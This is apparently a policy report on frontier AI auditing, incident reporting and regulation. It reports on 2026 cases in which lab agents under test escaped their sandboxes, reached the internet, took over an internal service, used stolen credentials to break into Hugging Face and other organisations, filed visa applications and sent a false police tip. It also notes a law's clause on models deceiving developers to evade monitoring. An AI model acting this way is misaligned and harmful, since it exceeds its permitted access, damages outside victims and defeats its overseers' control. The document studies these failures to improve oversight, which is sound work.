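An "audit" can be anything from a week of outside testing to a permanent team with access to everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show how thorough an audit is. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to trust much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they verify continuously and could detect a company trying to deceive them, which might be enough to support a treaty between rival countries. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

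These levels would make the accord more informative with little extra work. If a company announced that it had hired an auditor at the lowest level, investors and officials would know not to treat the result as proof that nobody had hidden anything. However, a high level can hide an audit's narrow scope, so a very thorough audit of one control could sound more impressive than a lighter audit of the whole company but be less useful.

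METR has the longest record of outside evaluation among the non-profits. It tested GPT-4 before release in 2023, when METR was still part of another organisation, and has since evaluated models from several labs. It does not charge the labs, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, published in August 2025, went further than most tests because METR saw the model's written reasoning and OpenAI answered questions about matters METR could not observe, such as how OpenAI had trained the model. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks it examined.

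METR disclosed that, as a condition of the extra access, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR's other reports had not required this approval. There is no sign that OpenAI changed the conclusion, but readers had to rely on METR to disclose the condition, and a less scrupulous evaluator might not have done so.

METR got better terms from Anthropic later that year, when it reviewed the company's report on whether its models might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but publicly criticised parts of the company's reasoning. This outside scrutiny made the review much closer to an audit. Even so, Anthropic chose the subject and invited the reviewer, and a lab that expected a bad review could decline to ask for one.

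### Who pays the auditor

Under the accord, the company being audited chooses its auditor and presumably pays it. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress barred auditors from selling many of those services to the companies they audit, made boards' audit committees responsible for hiring auditors, and created a public body to inspect auditors' work.

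The best evidence on how much payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator. Factories in the comparison group continued to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

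Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. Measuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than judging whether a model is safe. If anything, this makes lenient auditing a bigger problem for AI, because it is harder to catch when nobody can repeat the measurement.

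The six signatories could copy most of this without a new law. Each would pay into a common fund, and an organisation that none of them controls would assign the auditors, set the fees and recheck a sample of the work. There are few qualified auditors, so fully random assignment might not be practical. Instead, a company could choose from two or three candidates and appoint one for a fixed term of several years. The company could not dismiss the auditor early, so the auditor would have less to fear from reporting bad news.

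If the companies refuse to set up a fund, the independent board committee should at least hire the auditor itself and publish the fee and any other business the auditor does with the company. An auditor that helped design a control should not audit it, as Desai argues.

### Employees as a source of information

An auditor who visits for a few weeks sees only the records it asks for, and may not know which ones to request, as employees do. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to emails that the newspaper saw, executives had pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The public learned about the warnings only after the accident. If a board committee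 had heard them in time, it could have asked why the company was hurrying.

Employees take a risk when they criticise their lab. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements. The next month, a group of current and former staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on labs to let employees raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

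California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers. A large developer may not punish an employee for telling the authorities, or a manager with the power to investigate, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe this. The company must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to its directors at least once a quarter.

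The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might have to rely on general whistleblower laws. Those laws often protect people who report a crime, but a lab can do something dangerous that is legal, such as shortening its tests before a launch. A company that wants to hear about such decisions can write access to the same channel into the contracts of all staff and contractors.

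Whistleblowers can be mistaken, and some have grievances. A lab also has good reason to restrict what staff tell outsiders, because an unreleased model is valuable. An auditor can help with both problems, because it is bound by confidentiality and can check a claim against the company's records. The audit contract should therefore let any employee contact the auditor without telling a manager. The auditor should tell the board committee how many concerns it received and how many it could confirm.

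## Reporting incidents and sharing warnings

Employees and auditors can warn a lab's board, but people outside the lab may need the same warning. A rival lab may be running a similar test, and a company may not have noticed that an AI agent has entered its systems. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. California and the European Union already had laws on reporting AI incidents, but the public learned of these cases because companies chose to announce them.

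### Sharing, reporting and response

Suppose an agent under test breaks into a hospital's booking system. The lab has to stop the agent and help the hospital recover, which is incident response. It may have to notify a public authority, which is incident reporting. It can also tell other labs what went wrong so they can check their own tests, which is information sharing.

People often confuse these activities. The Frontier Model Forum wrote *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) to distinguish them. The table follows the forum's scheme and adds a row on confidentiality.

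| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Any lab, researcher or agency taking part | The lab responsible for the model | The lab's technical, legal and security teams |
| Receiver | The other participants | A designated public authority | The people affected, and specialists or agencies that can help |
| Timing | Continuous, ideally before any harm | After a qualifying event, by a deadline | As soon as someone finds the incident |
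| Confidentiality | Private to the group, with limits on use | Set by law; the authority may publish summaries | Details go to those who need them to act |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing the damage and recovering |

The distinctions are useful, but the forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and its advice suits them. It recommends defining reportable incidents narrowly, with input from those companies. It would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, a service the forum itself provides. It also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against rules that would require a company to report whenever it warns a peer.

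Some of these arguments are sound. An authority that received thousands of trivial reports could miss an important one, and a lab might stop warning its rivals if every warning led to an investigation. The argument about deadlines is weaker, because a law can require a short notice immediately and the full analysis later. An official drafting a reporting rule should also ask hospitals, banks and other likely victims what they would want to know and how soon.

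### The forum's agreement of March 2025

The agreement among the forum's six members covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak. Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it, and the people behind those attempts. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

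If one lab found a jailbreak that also worked on its rivals' models, it would first check that the finding fitted one of the forum's categories, then share the details through the forum's confidential system. The system has legal terms to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law. Recipients could use the details only for nine listed safety or security purposes, such as testing their own safeguards or improving their monitoring. The forum's public accounts give no deadline for passing on a warning and do not make clear whether every warning goes to all six members.

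In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their safety work. The forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or dangerous ends. It planned to try sharing with frontier companies outside its membership, and was still working on this in May.

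Outsiders cannot check these achievements. The update does not give the number of warnings, how many members sent one, how long they took to arrive, or an example of a flaw that a member fixed as a result. One of the six companies might have sent nearly all the warnings. The forum could publish yearly figures on all of this without revealing any attack, much as banks' fraud-sharing groups can count cases without naming customers.

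The forum handles only sharing among peers. Its slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop state that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. The US government has started a separate group where AI developers and essential services, such as hospitals and energy networks, can share software weaknesses that AI systems find, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

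### What the law requires

Stable arrangements for incident reporting are rare, as the 24-country assessment found, but two laws already apply to frontier labs. California's frontier AI law, known as SB 53, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
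- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

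The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, sets deadlines. A lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

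| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US task force, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of the four events above | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Incidents involving a company's models |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | Immediately |
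| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Federal officials |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Fines | None stated |

The federal demand is the newest and least clear. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the White House's testing framework had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models. On 9 October the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents and fix them. According to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026), the force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or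 means of enforcement.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. A company that ignored the demand would probably not be breaking a rule, but it would risk angering a government that has other powers over it, such as export controls.

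A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June would make reporting a legal duty. The duty would cover a model's dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), so a lab might have to report before anything had gone wrong.

### How news of the 2026 breaches travelled

OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The timeline is based on OpenAI's later technical report and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

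| Date | Who learned what | How |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test and advised that it need not stop | A monitoring alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | An alert after the service failed |
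| 16 July | The public learned that an AI agent had hacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations | Direct contact |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |
| 24 July | Anthropic identified three break-ins by its own models, the earliest from April | A review prompted by OpenAI's announcement |
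| 27 July | Anthropic's testing partner and two of the three organisations learned of them | Anthropic |
| 30 July | The public learned of them | Anthropic's announcement |

The worst delays were inside OpenAI. After the discovery on 5 July, the company took the service offline and told the software's maker about the flaw, then resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of what the agents were doing.

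A legal duty to report would probably not have helped at that point. Even if SB 53 had covered the discovery of 5 July, OpenAI would have had until 20 July to report it, a week after the break-in ended. The forum is right that a reporting rule cannot replace the ability to respond. A rule keeping tests off until someone outside the testing team approved a restart would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

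Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself but did not know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It therefore could not warn the lab responsible. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's model three days later, when OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. A shared method of tracing an agent to its developer could have saved some of that time.

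Anthropic credits OpenAI's public disclosure with prompting it to check 141,006 of its own test runs. It began two days after OpenAI's announcement and found the break-ins within a day. Its account does not mention a warning through the forum, although both companies are members and their agreement covers models acting autonomously. OpenAI may also have warned Anthropic privately, but a public warning reaches companies outside the forum, including Hugging Face and the victims.

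Anthropic waited from Friday to Monday to notify the affected organisations. Three days is quick for a large company with lawyers to consult, but an organisation with an exposed password would have wanted to know on the Friday. The organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins, and it had still not reached one organisation when it published.

### What followed

OpenAI stopped the tests involved, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model that had caused most of the damage. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its findings and asked METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, with its board's safety committee overseeing the review (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also found that agents had used exposed credentials on four other services, and promised to notify the owners directly.

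OpenAI's first account left many questions open. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner of Georgetown University asked the company for far more detail "so we can learn from it rather than blowing past it". The later technical report provided much of that detail, including the missed alerts. A company that only has to file a first notice by a deadline could stop after an announcement like the one in July, so a reporting law should also require a final account.

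In early August, UK AISI and OpenAI disclosed further incidents on the same day (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). UK AISI's report concerned Anthropic's Mythos 5, so a government tester was now reporting on a lab's model as well as on its own mistake.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to follow a common set of practices, such as blocking internet access by default and monitoring agents as they work. In this case, the lesson from one incident reached other organisations, but only those that needed Anthropic's permission to test.

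The authorities played a smaller part. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the policy researcher Zaheed Kara notes that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face break-in, but that California officials judged it to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. That is unsurprising, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. But an AI system that breaks out of a test and hacks a company is an obvious warning of worse to come, so the threshold is too high for a law on catastrophic risk. The EU's rules covered the case, and the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December. But Kara points out that those rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of its lessons with other developers.

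### Deadlines that start too late

In October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by models under test. One model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website, one in May and the rest in August. Another sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

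Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A deadline that starts when a lab discovers an incident, as California's does, gives the lab no incentive to look for problems, and a lab that monitors its agents poorly will have less to report. A regulator could require labs to review the records of high-risk tests within a fixed time, perhaps a week. It should also ask labs to state in every report when the incident happened, when they found it and when they told the people affected.

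Labs can settle in advance whom they will call. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file their plans for particular crises with a public authority. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. A lab's plan for a break-in by one of its agents might be:

1. Stop the test and preserve the records at once.
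2. Tell the affected organisation the same day, including at weekends.
3. Send the authority a short notice within two or three days, marked as provisional.
4. Warn other labs that run similar tests, without naming the victim.
5. Send the authority a full account within 60 days, and publish a version without details that would help an attacker.

### Reasons to stay silent

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer points out that these facts would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Mengesha describes the wider problem as one of diffuse benefits and concentrated costs. If a lab reports a failure, all its rivals can avoid repeating it, but only that lab faces the lawsuits and headlines.

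The disclosures of July 2026 are only limited evidence that labs will report anyway. OpenAI's is weak evidence because Hugging Face had already gone public, had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own investigation, and might well have gone on to identify the company. Anthropic's is better evidence, since the victims it reached had noticed nothing and it could probably have kept quiet. But a rival had just admitted something worse, and Anthropic used the occasion to list how its own incidents differed. A lab that finds the next serious failure when no rival is in the news will have less reason to disclose it.

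Governments can penalise companies for failing to report incidents, or reduce the consequences for those that do report. Kara recommends trying out safe harbours, rules that protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and fully. The US task force seems to be moving in this direction. In November it advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website.

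Such advice would not bind state prosecutors or stop a victim from suing. It also needs limits, because a company could otherwise use a quick report to escape the consequences of gross carelessness. A sensible safe harbour would stop anyone from using what a company writes in the report as evidence against it, but would leave victims free to prove their case in other ways. It would also lapse if the company hid something important.

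### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but did not. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no one outside the lab is affected. Under the guidance, a near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance provides channels for reporting both to the three agencies.

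Under these definitions, the events of 5 July inside OpenAI would probably have been a control incident, a week before Hugging Face suffered any damage. Anthropic's review in August gives an example of a near miss. It found that models had used several faults in the barriers around its tests, but had not compromised any outside system. Other labs would benefit from knowing what the faults were.

Kara wants mandatory reporting to include near misses, while the forum prefers to leave them to voluntary channels. The forum's worry about volume has some basis, since labs run hundreds of thousands of tests and agents often try things they should not. But break-ins are rare. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it checked, so an authority that waited for real harm would have very little to learn from. A reasonable compromise would require reports when an agent gets past a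 security barrier, which is fairly easy to identify, and leave failed attempts and odd behaviour to voluntary reporting.

### What aviation's confidential reporting shows

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

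The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details, alerts the authorities to hazards and publishes the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

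The most useful part of this for AI is the choice of who receives the reports. A lab's staff may withhold things from a regulator that they would tell a body with no power to fine their employer. A national institute without regulatory powers could receive the reports, provided the law barred it from passing names to regulators. Under the American guidance, reports instead go to agencies that include the NSA, whose director also decides which models need testing before release. A lab might reasonably wonder whether a candid report would affect the release of its next model.

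Anonymity would work less well for AI than for aviation. A report from one of thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but there are so few frontier labs that an expert could often guess which one had a particular failure. To protect the source, the recipient might have to combine several cases before publishing, or wait some months. Individual pilots and air traffic controllers can report without their employer's approval, so an AI reporting system modelled on NASA's should accept reports directly from engineers and outside testers.

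Confidential reporting also works in aviation because there are other sources of information. Airlines must report accidents, and independent investigators examine the wreckage regardless of what anyone has reported in confidence. A government that offered labs confidentiality without requiring them to report serious incidents would be copying only part of this system.

### When labs and government keep a finding secret

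Some warnings would do harm if made public. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, messages and state secrets. *The New York Times* reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

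On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, they had restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The labs and the government seem to agree on keeping the details secret for now, but they may disagree on whether to keep looking for weaknesses.

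Temporary secrecy is normal in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker and waits, often for about 90 days, before publishing. Flaws in cryptography can take much longer to fix, because banks, phone makers and governments may all have to replace a method built into their systems. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, writing that month, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. By the same reasoning, secrecy is useful only for a limited time, since a rival state with a similar model could find the same weakness while the public remained unprotected.

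A further difficulty is that the NSA, which receives the reports, also spies on foreign communications, so it could have reasons to keep a weakness secret after a fix was ready. People outside the government cannot tell whether the secrecy is for defence or spying, and foreign banks that use the same methods may not know that they need to prepare.

An agreement to withhold a finding should therefore have an end date. The parties could extend it only by giving reasons to someone outside the NSA and the labs, such as a congressional committee with security clearance. The companies could also disclose which bodies they have told, such as the standards agencies and software makers that would have to design the replacements. Neither step would help an attacker, and with both in place, the public would know that somebody was working on a fix.

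## Adding legal force: regulators and supervised self-regulation

A lab that turns away a national institute or leaves a consortium usually breaks no law. Legislators who want it to face consequences have two main options. They can create a public regulator with power over the labs, as the European Union has. Or they can make the labs join a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules for its members under a public regulator's supervision. American stockbrokers work under this system, and in 2026 the idea of copying it for frontier AI reached the White House.

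### The powers of the EU's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the EU's executive, the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber-attacks and loss of control.

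If the office suspects that a lab is breaking these rules, it can take the following steps:

1. It requests documents and information from the lab.
2. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the lab to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the lab, after giving it a chance to respond to the preliminary findings. The lab can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

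The largest possible fine is 3% of the company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

The office can also fine a lab just for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, according to Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted in The Next Web. This power is the biggest practical difference from voluntary testing. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. A lab that withheld access like that today would risk a fine if the Act covered the model.

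One way to comply with the Act is to follow the voluntary code of practice. Most leading Western labs have signed it, but Meta has not, as Euronews (2026) reports. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

The office can draw on more than what labs tell it. It has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and separate channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on a lab's model. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it.

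Its main weakness may be political. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. The Commission decides whether to fine an American lab and also negotiates the EU's trade deals, so it would have to deal with any tariffs that followed a fine.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were the office's first hard case. On 31 July, two days before the office's new powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology,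 said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether labs run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A regulator has to give companies time to answer, and a court might overturn a hasty decision. But almost five months had passed since the break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI had released a new flagship model in that time.

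The outcome of the proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether it does. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers argue that the office has no jurisdiction over the incidents. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

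Both sides can find some support in the text of the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although legislators probably did not have an accidental escape in mind when they wrote that. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks from developing a model as well as from using it.

The exemption could apply to one model in an incident but not to another. One of the OpenAI models that broke out was Sol, the company's flagship, according to The Next Web. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would find it hard to claim the exemption for it. But the exemption could still cover the research model that did most of the damage, because that model was unreleased.

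If the lawyers are right, this is a serious gap, because an unreleased model with its safeguards off can do more harm than any model on sale. A legislature drafting its own law could avoid this by basing the duties on what a model can do, whether or not the lab has released it.

### How FINRA regulates stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it.

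A firm that wants to trade shares for the public has to join FINRA, and more than 3,200 firms have done so. Their fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, which Thomas notes is almost as large as the SEC's. Member firms elect some of FINRA's board governors, but governors from outside the industry currently outnumber industry governors 12 to 10.

FINRA drafts the rules, and the SEC decides whether they take effect. For example, on 22 January 2026 FINRA filed changes to two of its rules on raising money for companies, and the SEC published notice of them five days later in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing* (2026). A major revision often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days.

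FINRA's staff examine firms and investigate suspected violations. FINRA can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or ban it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA accounts for fines separately from its operating budget and restricts how it uses them (FINRA, 2026), which reduces its incentive to fine firms to raise money.

Compulsory membership gives these penalties their force, because a broker that FINRA expels can rarely stay in business.

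### The proposals of 2026

Thomas's April plan to turn the Frontier Model Forum into a regulator would make membership compulsory and create a new federal agency to supervise the forum. For example, if a model scored above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the lab would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the lab released the model without doing so, the forum could suspend the model and fine the lab.

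Google adopted the FINRA structure in June and called its version a "FARO", according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), a follow-up published in July. Google's version would also apply to foreign models. In the long run, Google wants each country to test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan on 14 July. Under it, a new standards body would test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release. Labs would submit models voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved effective, they would have to submit a model before releasing it in the United States.

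Accounts differ on how long testers would have before a model's release. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that labs would submit models at least 30 days before release, which would guarantee testers a month. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describe a period of up to 30 days, which would guarantee them no minimum time. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are also a maximum.

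Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal).

| | Thomas, April | Hassabis, July | White House plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory from the start | Voluntary, then compulsory | Not settled |
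| Supervisor | A new federal agency | The federal government | The SEC |
| Money | Fees from labs | Leading labs | Not settled |
| Who has a say | One board seat per lab, plus independent directors | Independent experts and the open-source community, and presumably labs | AI companies and Wall Street firms, which would set standards together |

Hassabis's plan attracted support from people who rarely agree. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct government control. The labs had reason to be interested because, after the June export controls, they wanted predictable rules.

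Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the pragmatic case for the voluntary stage but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the system compulsory. His criticism is fair, because Hassabis would make the system compulsory once the tests were judged to work, and a lab that disliked the tests could keep arguing that they did not.

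The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The president does not appear to have signed one since. In September the White House obtained its voluntary accord instead. The standards authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up is not a substitute for supervised self-regulation, because it has no public supervisor.

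Thomas thinks a full version needs a statute, but he suggests a stopgap. The president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among labs that protects them from antitrust claims. Federal agencies could then limit their AI purchases to companies that met the resulting standards.

### Who would supervise the supervised body

The SEC has the most experience of overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but it has no specialists in biological weapons or AI-driven hacking. In July, Thomas favoured building a supervisor from the government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, and keeping it in the Commerce Department but separate from NIST. A drawback is that Commerce traditionally promotes industry. Thomas argues that the choice of agency matters less than it once did, because the president can now remove the heads of independent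 agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the politics of the day.

He sees this as a reason to prefer self-regulation, since the president could not dismiss the board of a private body. The protection would be only partial, because a determined White House could still exert considerable influence through the supervisor. Under his design, the supervisor could reject the body's rules, veto candidates for its board and impose its own rules if the body failed to act.

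The body could also pay market salaries. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so employing 100 would cost $100 million, ten times CAISSI's budget. Congress could in theory let a public regulator pay the same, but Thomas points out that it has never written such a law.

### Capture and FINRA's record

A body funded by its members' fees has a reason to be lenient with them. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly, and that Nasdaq dealers had unduly influenced its regulatory work. The SEC required the organization to bring in substantial public representation.

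In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA argues that giving up Nasdaq in 2006 removed the old conflict of interest, and that its professional staff, not board members, control enforcement decisions. These arguments are reasonable, but an AI body's public majority should still be in the statute, so that the industry would have to persuade Congress to remove it.

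FINRA's critics say that it is too lenient even with a public majority. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring brokers over investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as restricted, it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 candidates. (SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it is not a neutral observer.)

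Thomas replies that scandals have led to reforms. After Bernie Madoff's fraud collapsed, for example, FINRA created an office for whistleblowers. Thomas adds that the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and repeatedly judged that its benefits outweigh its known weaknesses. But investors can recover some of their money, while nobody can reverse a pandemic, so reform after a scandal is a poor model for catastrophic risks.

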